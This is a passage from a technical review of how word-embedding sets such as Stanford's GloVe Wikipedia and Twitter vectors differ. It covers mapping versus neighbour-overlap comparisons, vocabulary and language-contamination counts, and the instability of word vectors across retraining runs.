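Both studies found differences for *bc* and *ill*, so these two differences are unlikely to come from a quirk of word2vec, GloVe or the mapping. Tan and colleagues filtered their tweets by language, so slang and differences in sense can appear without large amounts of foreign text. None of the neighbours they print is obviously Spanish, but they print neighbours for only seven words, none of them common in Spanish. We can't tell from their paper whether the filter would have kept *solo* among English neighbours.

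Boggust and colleagues inferred from these neighbours that Stanford had trained the Twitter set on multilingual data. The inference is reasonable, but "multilingual" is a loose term here, because foreign neighbours can turn up even in a corpus that is almost entirely English. In another of their case studies, which used vectors trained on English books, *les* had the same few French neighbours in the 1900s as in the 1990s, presumably from names and quotations.

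*Solo* and *era* are stronger evidence than *les*, because their Spanish uses had to outweigh ordinary English ones. A word's neighbour list switches language when about half the word's uses are in the other language, so something like half of the uses of *solo* in Stanford's tweets were Spanish. A few per cent of Spanish tweets could be enough to produce that, so we can't estimate from these examples how much Spanish the corpus contains. The examples may also understate the effect of the Spanish, because the tool could only choose neighbours from the 3,303 shared words, and any Spanish neighbour therefore had to be among the 10,000 most common words of Wikipedia and newswire too.

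Boggust and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia vectors would work better for classifying formal customer reviews, and the Twitter vectors for casual or multilingual ones. This is a sensible guess, but they didn't train a classifier to check it.

### Whether the comparison needs a mapping

Errors in the mapping look just like differences in how words are used. Tan and colleagues' matrix has 300 weights for each number it produces, but they fitted it to only 1,000 words, so it will suit those words better than the rest. They noted that the Wikipedia and Twitter vectors for *I* and *you*, which are common in tweets and rare in Wikipedia, ended up close together after the mapping. This is weak evidence that the mapping works for other words, since both were almost certainly among the 1,000 used to fit it.

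Most later researchers allow only rotations and reflections, a method known as orthogonal Procrustes. It leaves every cosine within a set unchanged, whereas an unrestricted matrix can also stretch the space. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), which compares vectors from Wikipedia with vectors from the Chinese encyclopaedia Baidu Baike, first centres each set and rescales its columns, because the same arrangement of words produces smaller angles when it sits further from the origin.

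Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021) object to mapping altogether in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*. Mapping tries to match every word's vector in one corpus to its vector in the other, even when the word's use has changed. It may therefore pull together the two vectors of a changed word and, as a result, push apart those of an unchanged word. Tan and colleagues fitted their mapping on only the 1,000 most common words, which reduces this problem if very common words change less, but doesn't remove it.

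Their alternative is the measure that Tan and colleagues used only as a check. It is the number of words that appear among a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours in both sets; the fewer there are, the bigger the presumed change. This needs no mapping, because a rotation doesn't change which words are near each other. Boggust and colleagues defend their own tool in the same way, and add that it works even when the two sets' vectors have different numbers of dimensions. It could therefore compare the 200-dimensional Twitter vectors with the 300-dimensional Wikipedia ones.

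Gonen and colleagues tested the two approaches on several pairs of corpora, most of them tweets. One test compared tweets by celebrities born between 1990 and 2009 with tweets by celebrities born between 1950 and 1969. The neighbour method ranked *dam* near the top of its list. The word was close to *damm* and *huh* in the younger group's vectors and to *river* and *reservoir* in the older group's. *Dem* meant "them" in the younger group's tweets and "Democrat" in the older group's. The mapping method's top ten included the names *leo*, *cole* and *carter*. Names are hard to map from one set of vectors to another, so they fill the top of such lists unless someone filters them out.

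They also retrained the vectors with new random seeds and counted how many of the top-ranked words were the same both times. The neighbour method's lists overlapped more on every pair of corpora, at every list length they tried. *A Greek Parliament Proceedings Dataset for Computational Linguistics and Political Analysis* (2022) reports a similar test on parliamentary speeches from the 1990s and the 2010s, in which the neighbour method was again the most stable over ten runs per method.

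Longer neighbour lists gave steadier results, and Gonen and colleagues' method was clearly the more stable one with about 250 or more neighbours. Boggust and colleagues used 50, a fairly short list, though their vocabulary was also much smaller. To account for variation between training runs, researchers now often train each set of vectors several times. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used three runs per corpus.

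The two approaches are closer in accuracy than in stability. Gonen and colleagues compared both rankings with human ratings of small sets of German words. On 21 words that differ between kinds of text, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.859 for the neighbour method and 0.800 for the mapping method. On 19 words that differ between periods, it was 0.59 for the neighbour method and 0.814 for the mapping method. Comparing Wikipedia with Twitter is more like the first test, but with only about 20 words in each test, neither result is strong evidence.

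Enggaard, Lohse and colleagues (2023) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Dialectograms*, which compares how two political forums on Reddit use the same words. They copied one forum's comments, paired up about 11% of the words, and swapped the words in each pair in anywhere from a few to all of their occurrences, so they knew how much each word had changed. Of the measures they compared, cosine distance after mapping best recovered the amount of swapping. They also looked up which word in the other set was closest to each mapped vector. It was generally the word itself only if they had swapped less than half of its occurrences.

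The theory of mixed senses predicts that threshold. Mapped distance is therefore probably better for measuring how far a word has moved, and neighbour lists for seeing what it has moved towards.

Some tasks require a mapping between the two sets of vectors. A word missing from one set, for example, has no neighbours there to compare. *From sunblock to softblock* projected modern vectors into an older set to find where new words would have sat in the earlier vocabulary. *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (2025) used a mapping to put vectors from one period into a sentiment model built on vectors from another. The predicted sentiment became more positive with vectors from more recent news.

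A simpler method is to pick a word and measure its cosine with a few chosen words in each set of vectors, though this only finds differences that somebody thought to look for. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) does this for New Zealand English. *Rubber* was closer to *pencil*, and *twink* (a correction fluid there) closer to *pen*, in vectors trained on New Zealand Reddit communities than in Google News vectors or vectors from other countries' forums. In those broader sets, *rubber* was closer to *sex* and *twink* to *bear*.

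### Missing, rare and hand-picked words

Neither mapping nor neighbour overlap can score a word that has a vector in only one of the sets. Tan and colleagues compared 505,121 words, which is 7% of the distinct words in their Wikipedia text and under 4% of those in their tweets. Most of the others are probably typos and one-offs. The loss is more serious in the GloVe comparison because it affects common words. That comparison dropped 6,697 of the 10,000 most frequent words in the Twitter set, the ones most typical of Twitter, because they weren't among the 10,000 most frequent in Wikipedia and newswire.

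Gonen and colleagues leave out words that are missing from one corpus, because a frequency count finds them and a word that is absent from a corpus hasn't changed its use there. That suits a linguist, but for someone choosing vectors for a classifier, a missing word may well matter more than a shifted one. Keeping only the shared vocabulary can also remove words that researchers care about, as it did with six of the target words when *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* compared Wikipedia with Baidu Baike.

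Rare words cause the opposite problem, seeming to have changed when they haven't. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, illustrate why with a word that has two equally common senses. If it occurs once in each of two corpora, there is a 50% chance that the two occurrences have different senses. If it occurs 1,000 times in each, there is practically no chance that one corpus contains only the first sense and the other only the second. Enggaard and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.51 between a word's frequency and its mapped distance in their forum data. They tried to remove this effect, for instance by deleting the direction in the vectors that varied most with frequency, but failed.

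A word's frequency also affects its neighbour list. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) measured the average cosine between random pairs of words in vectors trained on Wikipedia. In GloVe, words of similar frequency had moderate to high cosines, and words of very different frequency had low ones. So a word that is very common on Twitter but only fairly common in Wikipedia may get different neighbours because it is near different words in the frequency ranking. Boggust and colleagues kept only the 10,000 most common words but made no other correction for frequency.

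Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, argue that researchers should check any claimed pattern of meaning change against a control in which no meaning can have changed. When they did this for some proposed laws of semantic change, they found that the regularities were largely artefacts of the models and of word frequency, according to the survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018). For Wikipedia and Twitter, the obvious control would be to split one corpus in half at random, train vectors on each half and compare the results. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Boggust and colleagues did this. Their best examples hardly need a control, because chance is an implausible explanation for a difference as large as that between "because" and the Hellenistic period. A control would matter more for estimating how many of the other shared words really differ.

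We can't answer that question from the published examples, because the researchers chose them for being striking. Umarova and colleagues instead checked the words that a range of methods for detecting changes in meaning ranked highest. They compared posts from 2011–2013 with posts from 2017 on a forum for Liverpool Football Club supporters. For each method's top 15 words, annotators read up to five sentences per period and judged whether the main sense had changed. It had changed for three of the 15 with the method that averages a word's contextual vectors in each period, and for eight with the best of the basic methods, which first groups a word's uses into clusters. On a standard test collection comparing the 19th and 20th centuries, 12 to 14 of the same methods' top 15 words had changed.

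The Liverpool forum seems the better guide to Reddit or Twitter data because it is unfiltered social media, but both of its corpora came from the same community, and the gap between Wikipedia and Twitter is surely wider. Umarova and colleagues also excluded names. Their example is the footballer Fernando Torres, whose name appeared in new contexts after he left Liverpool but still meant the same man. By that standard *cameron* would be excluded, although a classifier would still have to handle it.

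Gonen and colleagues also tried comparing each word with others of similar frequency, much as Tan and colleagues did. With this correction, the averaging method found six real changes instead of three, but a method based on predicted substitute words found three instead of six, so correcting for frequency doesn't help every method. Gonen and colleagues recommend treating any such ranking as a list of candidates for a person to check.

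### Comparing individual uses

A static vector can't show which of a word's uses differ between two corpora, so recent methods use a contextual model instead. *Variance Matters* (Nagata, Takamura and colleagues, 2023) averages the vectors of all of a word's occurrences in each corpus and compares the lengths of the two averages. The average is shorter when a word has several senses, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out. For example, if a word has two senses, used equally often, with perpendicular vectors of length 1, the average has a length of 0.71. The method needs no mapping or neighbours, works on corpora of very different sizes, and can find the sentences that use the word in a sense the other corpus lacks.

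Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, match uses one by one. For each occurrence *a* in corpus *A*, they find the most similar occurrence *b* in corpus *B*, and average the distances:

$$\text{AMD}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\ \min_{b \in B}\bigl(1-\cos(a,b)\bigr)$$

Matching a word's uses in Wikipedia to its uses on Twitter can give a different result from matching them in the other direction. For *solo*, most Wikipedia uses should have a close match on Twitter, but the Spanish uses on Twitter should have few close matches in Wikipedia. This difference would distinguish a corpus that has gained a sense from one that has replaced one sense with another.

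Goworek and Dubossarsky tested this on collections in seven languages with human ratings of change. With general multilingual models, the correlation with the ratings was about 0.40, against about 0.35 for two standard measures that average over all uses. With a model trained to tell senses apart, a stricter version that pairs each use with only one other reached 0.694 after the vectors were somewhat compressed, against 0.643 for the better standard measure. The gains are modest, and all the tests compare periods, not kinds of text.

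A cruder approach is to fine-tune a language model on a community's text and see which words' vectors move most. In *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Kruk, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) did this with posts from three Reddit communities, and proposed that the tenth of words that moved most contains the community's slang. The evidence for this is thin, because they judged the word lists by eye and their numerical test measured how well the models filled in slang words blanked out of sentences. On the *World of Warcraft* examples, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.019, worse than the 0.064 of the model before fine-tuning.

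All of these methods need the sentences themselves, so nobody can use them on Stanford's Twitter vectors, which come without the tweets.

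## Counting the words and languages in each corpus

Stanford's Twitter file lists its words, so anyone can count them. Several research groups have also counted the words and languages in tweets they collected themselves. Counting doesn't require mapping one vector set to another or choosing neighbours, so it is a useful check on what the neighbour lists suggest about slang and foreign text.

### What is in the Twitter vocabulary

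*Twitter pre-trained word vectors* (2019), a repackaged copy of Stanford's file, reports 1,193,513 entries, about three times the 400,000 in the 2014 Wikipedia and newswire set. The entries average 6.73 characters, and the longest has 140, then the maximum length of a tweet. Only 4,874 entries (0.41%) contain more than one word, and one is a string of 17 Arabic words joined by underscores, almost certainly a hashtag. The dataset's page doesn't sort the entries by language or type. The files first appeared online on 16 August 2014, so none of the tweets can be newer.

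How the tweets are cleaned determines what can become an entry. Paulus and Pennington's *preprocess-twitter.rb*, a short script that Stanford offers for download, replaces web addresses, user names, numbers and common smileys with tags. It also has two other rules that matter for slang.

- **Hashtags:** the script swaps the # sign for a tag and splits the rest at capital letters, so *#GoodMorning* becomes two words. It can't split *#goodmorning*, which becomes the single word *goodmorning*.
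- **Lengthened words:** *wayyyy* becomes *way* plus a tag. The rule only works when the repeated letter ends the word, so *goooal* and *hahahaha* pass through unchanged.

No step in the script checks what language a tweet is in.

It isn't certain that Stanford prepared the released vectors with this script. Chris (2014), in *Perhaps bug in ruby regex for ALLCAPS?*, a thread in GloVe's online discussion group, pointed out that the rule for words in capitals didn't work, and Pennington corrected it. In 2017 another user, Ian, asked in the same thread whether Stanford had used the script, but nobody answered. The vector file contains the smiley *:o)* but not *(:*, although the script changes neither, and the file's tags are in lower case, while the script writes them in capitals.

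Lengthened words show how tweets inflate a vocabulary. Gray, Danforth and Dodds (2019), in *Hahahahaha, Duuuuude, Yeeessss!*, searched roughly 100 billion tweets from 2008 to 2016 and found 5,163 words that people stretch. Plain *goal* was about 100 times as common as its most common stretched form, and some people filled all 140 characters with a single stretched *goal*. Each spelling counts as a different word, so one dictionary word can supply many vocabulary entries if the corpus is large enough for its variants to reach the cut-off.

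To compare tweets with edited text fairly, we need the same word-frequency cut-off for both. Li, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Data Sets*, trained word2vec on English tweets and on a mixture of Reuters news, Wikipedia and web pages, and both times kept every word that occurred at least five times.

| Corpus | Words of text | Distinct words kept |
|---|---|---|
| English tweets, spam removed | 2.8 billion | 1.9 million |
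| English tweets, spam included | 4.9 billion | 2.7 million |
| News, Wikipedia and web pages | 6.7 billion | 1.4 million |

The tweets without spam contained about a third more distinct words than the edited text, in well under half as much text. Li and colleagues used only English tweets, so foreign languages can't explain most of the difference. Hashtags explain some of it, because they kept the # sign and counted each hashtag as its own word. Their spam filter removed chit-chat and profanity as well as advertisements, so the first row probably understates how varied the spelling on Twitter is.

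Most distinct words in a collection of tweets are too rare to get a vector. *Tracing State-Level Obesity Prevalence from Sentence Embeddings of Tweets* (2019) started from 261 million tweets posted in the United States in 2014, removed the non-English ones, and found 9.5 million distinct words, hashtags and emojis. Of these, 6.3 million occurred once and 8.9 million occurred fewer than ten times. A cut-off of ten occurrences would leave about 600,000, or 6%.

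The words that have vectors also go out of date. *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content* (2021) listed the 40,000 most common hashtags on Twitter each year. Compared with the 2013 list, the 2014 list differed by 58.75% and the 2019 list by 78.31%. For ordinary words, the figures were 18.31% and 37.49%. A file from 2014 therefore has vectors for many hashtags that are no longer common and lacks vectors for many that replaced them. This may partly explain why the Twitter vectors covered on average only 64.3% of the distinct words in the data for *EmoAtt at EmoInt-2017* (2017), which used them to rate the strength of emotion in tweets. Coverage could also be lower if the paper's tweets were split into words differently from those in the vectors' training corpus.

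Coverage looks much better when we count every word in running text. In *How Noisy Social Media Text, How Diffrnt Social Media Sources?*, Baldwin, Cook and colleagues (2013) checked 5 million words of English from each of several sources against a spelling dictionary. About 24% of the words in tweets were missing from it, against 19% in Wikipedia and 17% in the British National Corpus, a collection of mostly edited British text. They had already removed most hashtags, user names and links, which cut the figure for tweets by about a third. Replacing slang spellings with standard ones then lowered the figure for tweets to about 22% and hardly changed the figure for Wikipedia.

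Edited text has nearly as many non-dictionary words as tweets do, but in Wikipedia and the British National Corpus they are mostly names. Someone who classifies news reports needs vectors for those names, while someone who classifies tweets needs vectors for words like *tlkin* and *smh* ("shaking my head").

### New words and looser cut-offs in the 2024 vectors

Stanford's newer vectors seem to show the same thing happening over time. Carlson and colleagues report that the 2024 Wikipedia and newswire set has over 700,000 words that the 2014 set lacks, excluding numbers and words with non-Latin letters. They print 39 examples, including *covid*, *tiktok*, *rizz* (charm) and *skibidi* (a nonsense word from a series of online videos).

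Most of that increase follows from the change in cut-off. The 2014 set kept only the 400,000 most frequent words, while the 2024 set kept words that occurred at least 20 times, 1,291,146 in all. At least 891,146 of those had to be new to the list, even if the language hadn't changed. The 2024 corpus also counts the Gigaword newswire twice, so a word that occurs only there needs just ten real occurrences to be included.

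Some of the printed examples are not new words. *Idk* ("I don't know") and *retweet* were both common online before 2014, but not common enough in Wikipedia and newswire to make the top 400,000. A fairer measure of change would be how many of the 400,000 most frequent words in the 2024 corpus were missing from the 2014 vocabulary, but Carlson and colleagues don't report this. They chose a threshold of 20 because, of the several they tried, it produced vectors closest on average to the statistically optimal solution for the co-occurrence table.

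The same arithmetic doesn't apply to the 2024 Dolma set, which includes Reddit. Carlson and colleagues limited it to 1.2 million words, compared it with the 2.2 million words in the 2014 Common Crawl set, and still found over 500,000 new words. But the Common Crawl set keeps capital letters and the Dolma set doesn't. Carlson and colleagues describe subtracting the old list from the new one and don't mention lowercasing the old list first. If they didn't lowercase it, a name that the old set has only as *Theranos* would count as new when it appears as *theranos*, which is one of their examples. Their examples of new words also include *tarboosh*, an old word for a hat like a fez.

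The individual words are more informative than the totals. *Brainrot*, *bffr* ("be for real"), *highkey* and *situationship* are in the Dolma set but not in the 2024 Wikipedia and newswire set. Carlson and colleagues attribute this to the time slang takes to get from social media into Wikipedia. *Skibidi*, however, is in the Wikipedia and newswire set but not in the Dolma set. The Wikipedia text dates from July 2024 and the newest parts of the Dolma corpus from 2023, so for this word the date of the corpus probably mattered more than the kind of text. When choosing between the two sets for recent slang, it helps to look up the specific words needed.

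### How much of each corpus is in another language

Baldwin and colleagues also measured the mix of languages, using a program that labels each document with its main language. In a million tweets from September 2011, 40.6% were in English, 14.4% in Japanese, 9.8% in Portuguese and 9.3% in Spanish. In a million from February 2012, 43.9% were in English and 9.1% in Spanish. The program found all 97 languages it can identify. In English Wikipedia, 99.8% of articles were in English, and most of the others were lists of foreign names, places or titles, which the program had usually labelled correctly.

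These tweets are two or three years older than Stanford's file, and Stanford may have filtered its tweets in a way it didn't describe. If it didn't filter them, more than half of the tweets behind the "English" Twitter vectors were probably in other languages.

*Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) has the most detailed count for edited text and web pages. It covers six corpora used to train supposedly English language models. Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran a fastText language classifier on every line of each corpus, except for C4, where they used only the first 50 million documents (about 14% of it). They counted a line as non-English if the classifier gave another language a confidence above 0.6.

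The table shows their estimates, with Baldwin and colleagues' 2011 tweets added for comparison. We calculated the last column from the published counts.

| Corpus | Non-English tokens | Non-English share | English tokens per Spanish token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (web pages that read like stories) | 682,000 | 0.01% | 41,000 |
| BookCorpus (books) | 322,000 | 0.04% | 6,700 |
| English Wikipedia | 983,000 | 0.05% | 18,000 |
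| C4 (filtered web pages) | 406 million | 0.22% | 3,000 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 18.6 million | 0.29% | 1,900 |
| CC-News (news sites) | 201 million | 1.5% | 360 |
| Unfiltered tweets, 2011 | not counted | 59% of tweets | 4.4 (tweets) |

Corpora from general web crawls have a larger share of non-English text than Wikipedia or books, even after filtering. An estimated 406 million non-English tokens remain in C4 after a classifier removed non-English pages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer think Wikipedia is cleaner because human editors maintain it. The most common non-English language in CC-News is Albanian, with 42.5 million tokens, followed by Spanish with 36.6 million.

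The last column helps explain why *solo* and *dale* have Spanish neighbours in the Twitter set but not in the Wikipedia one. A word's neighbour list switches to Spanish when about half its uses are Spanish. In a corpus with 18,000 English tokens for every Spanish one, that happens only if the word is 18,000 times as frequent in Spanish as in English, and hardly any shared spelling could be. In the unfiltered tweets, the word needs to be only about 4.4 times as frequent in Spanish. The ratio for *era* is even lower, because it also means "was" in Portuguese, and there were only about 2.1 English tweets for each tweet in Spanish or Portuguese. *No* and *me* are very common in both English and Spanish, so they would probably keep mostly English neighbours.

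This calculation weights tweets in different languages equally, although their lengths may differ. It also leaves out smaller effects, such as the shift that 5% Spanish uses can cause in a word's vector under the logarithmic weighting of senses. A corpus such as CC-News could easily contain words with that share of Spanish uses.

### How far to trust the language counts

For each corpus, Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked their classifier by reading 200 random lines it had labelled non-English. The results depended heavily on the kind of text.

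| What the 200 lines contained | BookCorpus | Wikipedia | Stories | OpenWebText | CC-News | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only another language | 156 | 129 | 99 | 175 | 193 | 169 |
| English and another language, including translations | 15 | 18 | 19 | 6 | 1 | 26 |
| English with foreign names or titles | 1 | 28 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only English | 26 | 22 | 55 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| No language at all | 2 | 3 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

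In Stories, 77 of the 200 lines were errors, because they contained only English or no language. In CC-News there were 6. So the real foreign share of Stories is even smaller than estimated, while the estimate for CC-News is hardly affected. Many of the misclassified English lines in Stories were snippets of dialogue. Across all the corpora, misclassified English lines tended to be short and were often in non-standard English. One, from BookCorpus, was "Dere's buzzards circlin' ova dem trees."

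The check can't find foreign text that the classifier missed, because Blevins and Zettlemoyer didn't read the lines it had labelled English. A Spanish phrase inside a mostly English line would usually count as English, and so would a foreign line on which the classifier's confidence stayed below 0.6. The estimates are therefore too low, but nobody has measured by how much.

Short, informal messages are hard to classify by language, partly because classifiers rely on words and letter sequences, and each word adds only a little evidence. Suppose every word of a message is twice as likely to occur in English as in Spanish, and treat the words as independent. Twelve words then favour English by 4,096 to 1, but three words favour it by only 8 to 1. Baldwin and colleagues' tweets averaged about 12 words, with wide variation, while their Wikipedia articles averaged 281. Names and spellings shared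 between languages, such as *solo*, provide little evidence or favour the wrong language, and a short message may contain little else.

Informal spelling makes this worse, because *circlin'* and *ova* contain letter sequences that are rare in the edited English such classifiers usually learn from. The classifier has no label for slang or noise, so it still has to choose one of its languages. Many tweets also mix two languages, and a program that gives each tweet a single label will be partly wrong about them.

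Even after language filtering, a collection of tweets can contain far more Spanish than Wikipedia does. Suppose a filter keeps all the English tweets in Baldwin and colleagues' 2011 sample but also lets through 5% of the Spanish ones. That leaves about 87 English tweets for every Spanish one, which is still about 200 times the proportion of Spanish in Wikipedia. A stricter filter would remove more Spanish, but also more English written in dialect or slang, which is the text people want Twitter vectors for. Gray and colleagues chose a looser filter, keeping tweets with no language label as well as those labelled English.

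### Similarity between languages without foreign text

Blevins and Zettlemoyer also asked whether the foreign text explains why English language models can do some tasks in other languages. They tested contextual models such as RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more text, on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on in more than 50 languages. RoBERTa did better in languages that were more common in its training corpus, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 for its two sizes when its weights were frozen. Its performance correlated less strongly with a language's similarity to English. For T5, a model trained on C4, the correlation with the amount of text was only 0.13, perhaps because T5 can't represent many characters outside the Latin alphabet. These are only correlations, and Blevins and Zettlemoyer say the obvious next step is to retrain the models on text that is certainly all English.

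Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used Goldfish, a family of small language models, each trained on a single language. They first checked the training text by running a language classifier on 5,000 lines from each corpus. In the eight non-English corpora of their main analysis, at most five of the 5,000 lines (0.1%) were English, and most of these corpora had one English line or none. They estimate that this limits a model's exposure to English to about 1 megabyte in 1,000.

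The models still resembled each other. Zhou and colleagues gave each pair of models the same sentences in their two languages and compared the models' internal vectors using centred kernel alignment. This measure is 1 when two models arrange the sentences identically apart from rotation and overall scale. On one collection of translated sentences, it averaged 0.78 over 36 language pairs, against 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that the pairs no longer matched. They then fitted a rotation from one model's vectors to the other's, much like the mappings between Wikipedia and Twitter vectors. On new sentences, the nearest vector after rotation was the correct translation 88.7% of the time.

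They also tested whether the German model could use the rotated vectors. They took the English model's internal vector for one country, rotated it, and used it to replace the German model's vector for a second country in a sentence about the second country's capital. The first country's capital became more probable in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself and about 50% when it was a random vector.

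The audit relies on an imperfect classifier, which labelled only 84.4% of the Arabic lines as Standard Arabic, mostly because it mistook the rest for Arabic dialects. Some corpora for less common languages were also less clean. In Swahili, for example, 1.54% of the lines were English. But for the nine main languages, the amount of English seems far too small to account for such strong similarity, so the arrangements must be similar partly because people use the languages to describe the same world.

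That is consistent with Blevins and Zettlemoyer because the two studies tested different abilities. RoBERTa had to process German sentences directly, which is much easier for a model that has seen German before. Zhou and colleagues gave each model only its own language and used translated sentences to find the rotation that connected the models. The amount of foreign text also differs, from about a megabyte in a Goldfish corpus to more than 200 million tokens in RoBERTa's training text. Leakage may well help a large English model with other languages, even though separate models can become similar without it.

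A set of static vectors can list a Spanish word as a neighbour only if that word occurred in its training corpus. Two sets trained separately on English and Spanish text may have similar shapes, but their words are not aligned until somebody fits a mapping between them. So the Spanish neighbours of *solo* must come from Spanish text that leaked into Stanford's tweets.

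## How much vectors and predictions change from retraining alone

Suppose a word's ten nearest neighbours in a Wikipedia set and in a Twitter set have three words in common. The lists from two trainings on the same Wikipedia text might have only four in common, so we need to measure how much retraining alone changes the neighbours before we can judge the difference between the corpora.

Part of this noise comes from the random starting values that GloVe and word2vec both use. In word2vec, the random sampling of words and the order of the text can add more. Fixing the random seed makes every run give the same result, but that result is still arbitrary. *Bad Company* (Hellrich and Hahn, 2016) calls this "faux reliability".

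We learn very little by comparing the raw values from two training runs. In an image recognition example from *Measured or Real?* (2026), the same network trained with different seeds produced internal features with an average correlation of 0.003, which rose to 0.813 after a rotation aligned the two runs. A rotation needn't change a classifier's predictions, so the studies below compare neighbours or predictions instead.

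### Neighbour lists from repeated trainings

Hellrich and Hahn trained word2vec three times with identical settings on five-word snippets from Google Books, and counted how often all three models agreed on a word's nearest neighbour. They did this for English fiction and for German books, each from 1900–1904 and from 2005–2009. On the older English fiction, the models agreed for only 11% of words after one pass through the text and for 40% after ten passes. The highest agreement in any of their set-ups was 57%, on the newer English fiction, which has about 33 times as many snippets as the older.

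Some of the disagreements were harmless. The nearest neighbour of *mouse* was *mice* in one model, *rat* in another and *cat* in the third. But for *romantic*, a fairly common word, the nearest neighbours were *lazzaroni* (a name for the poor of Naples), *fanciful* and *melancholies*. The three models still scored almost the same on a standard word-similarity test, so a good average score doesn't show that individual words are stable.

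Comparing a word's ten nearest neighbours is a slightly more lenient test than comparing only the nearest one. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on about 690,000 words of arts articles from the *New York Times*. On average, two of the three lists of neighbours for *international* shared four of their ten words, and only *metropolitan* and *national* appeared in all three.

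They then measured the overlap for 2,521 words across seven corpora, three training methods and five vector lengths, repeating the training five times for methods that involve randomness. Overlap was substantially higher when both sets came from the same corpus than from different ones. This is good evidence that the corpus has an effect beyond retraining noise, although the largest corpus, proceedings of the European Parliament, has only about 61 million words.

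Wendlandt and colleagues found that a word's frequency explained almost none of the variation in overlap once they accounted for other factors, such as its part of speech. But they used only words that occur in all seven corpora, which leaves out the rarest ones. Frequency on its own was associated with stability in their data, and Hellrich and Hahn also found a link, especially in English.

Neither study separates the effect of a new seed from the effect of slightly different text. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, did this with six small corpora of newspaper articles, Reddit posts and court opinions. They trained 50 models with each of four methods in each of three settings:

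- **Fixed:** the same documents in the same order, so only the method's own randomness varies.
- **Shuffled:** the same documents in random order.
- **Bootstrap:** a random sample of documents, as many as in the original corpus, in which a document can appear more than once or not at all.

Shuffling added little to the variation in the fixed setting, while bootstrap sampling consistently added more. In opinions from a US appeals court, no word appeared in all seven lists of neighbours for *pregnancy* from seven bootstrap runs of word2vec. One list included *viability* and *abortion*, another *incarceration* and *birthday*, and a third *stepfather* and *grandmother*. A researcher who trained a single model could have drawn quite different conclusions about how judges discuss pregnancy, depending on the run. GloVe was more stable for *evolution* in posts from a Reddit science forum, where *selection*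 came first in all seven runs, though the words below it changed.

A bootstrap sample changes the corpus substantially, though, leaving out about 37% of the documents on average. Court opinions in this corpus average about 2,100 words, so dropping one can remove most uses of a rare word. Antoniak and Mimno found less variation when they sampled single sentences, and more when they used only a fifth of a corpus. They advise anyone studying a small corpus to average similarities over about 20 bootstrap samples.

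Stability also depends on the training method. Wendlandt and colleagues found GloVe the most stable and word2vec much less so. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (Borah, Barman and Awekar, 2021) ranked fastText first, then GloVe, then word2vec. PPMI, which compresses a table of pointwise mutual information with negative values set to zero, was nearly as stable as GloVe for Wendlandt and colleagues but the most variable method for Antoniak and Mimno. This is probably because Antoniak and Mimno's version randomly skipped some occurrences of common words, while the other version had no random step. Vector length also has an effect. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) reports that several studies found neighbour lists stopped becoming more stable at around 300 numbers per word.

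Stanford's released embeddings were trained on billions of words, far more than most of these corpora contain, so the vectors for most common words probably change less with retraining than these results suggest. This is less likely to be true of a slang word that only just made it into the vocabulary.

### Error bars for individual word vectors

Training 20 or 50 sets of vectors on billions of words takes a lot of computation. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) introduces GloVe-V, a method that estimates the uncertainty of each GloVe vector from a single training run.

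The idea is to hold everything fixed except one word's vector. GloVe's sum then becomes an ordinary weighted regression, which predicts the logarithms of the word's co-occurrence counts from the vectors of its context words. Regression has a standard formula for the uncertainty of its estimates:

$$\Sigma_i = \sigma_i^2\left(\sum_{j} f(X_{ij})\,\tilde{w}_j\tilde{w}_j^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

Here σ<sub>i</sub>² measures how poorly the fitted vector matches the word's counts. The sum is over the context words that occur near word *i*, with the same weights *f* as in GloVe. Each additional context word adds to the sum, and the formula inverts the sum, so more data means less uncertainty. The result is the covariance matrix of the vector's components, which we can use to calculate an error bar for any cosine.

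Vallebueno and colleagues ranked health-care occupations by their similarity to *doctor* in embeddings trained on a corpus of 20th-century American English. The differences among the top three were not statistically significant, and neither were those among the fourth to tenth. The difference between *surgeon* and *dentist*, for example, had a p-value of 0.10. So if these words rank in a different order in two corpora, that alone isn't evidence that their usage differs.

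These error bars cover only the uncertainty from having few co-occurrences. They hold the corpus, the training settings and the context words' vectors fixed, so they could understate how far a vector moves when any of these changes. They can also be wider or narrower than bootstrap error bars. For example, a rare word that many documents use in the same way will look stable under the bootstrap, because every sample gives similar counts, but GloVe-V can still give it a wide error bar because those counts are sparse.

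The method also requires the co-occurrence counts, so nobody can apply it to Stanford's Twitter vectors with only the downloaded file. It works only for words that have more distinct context words than the vector has dimensions. In a corpus of *New York Times* articles, 96% of words met this condition with 50 dimensions, but only 36% did with 300.

### How many predictions change

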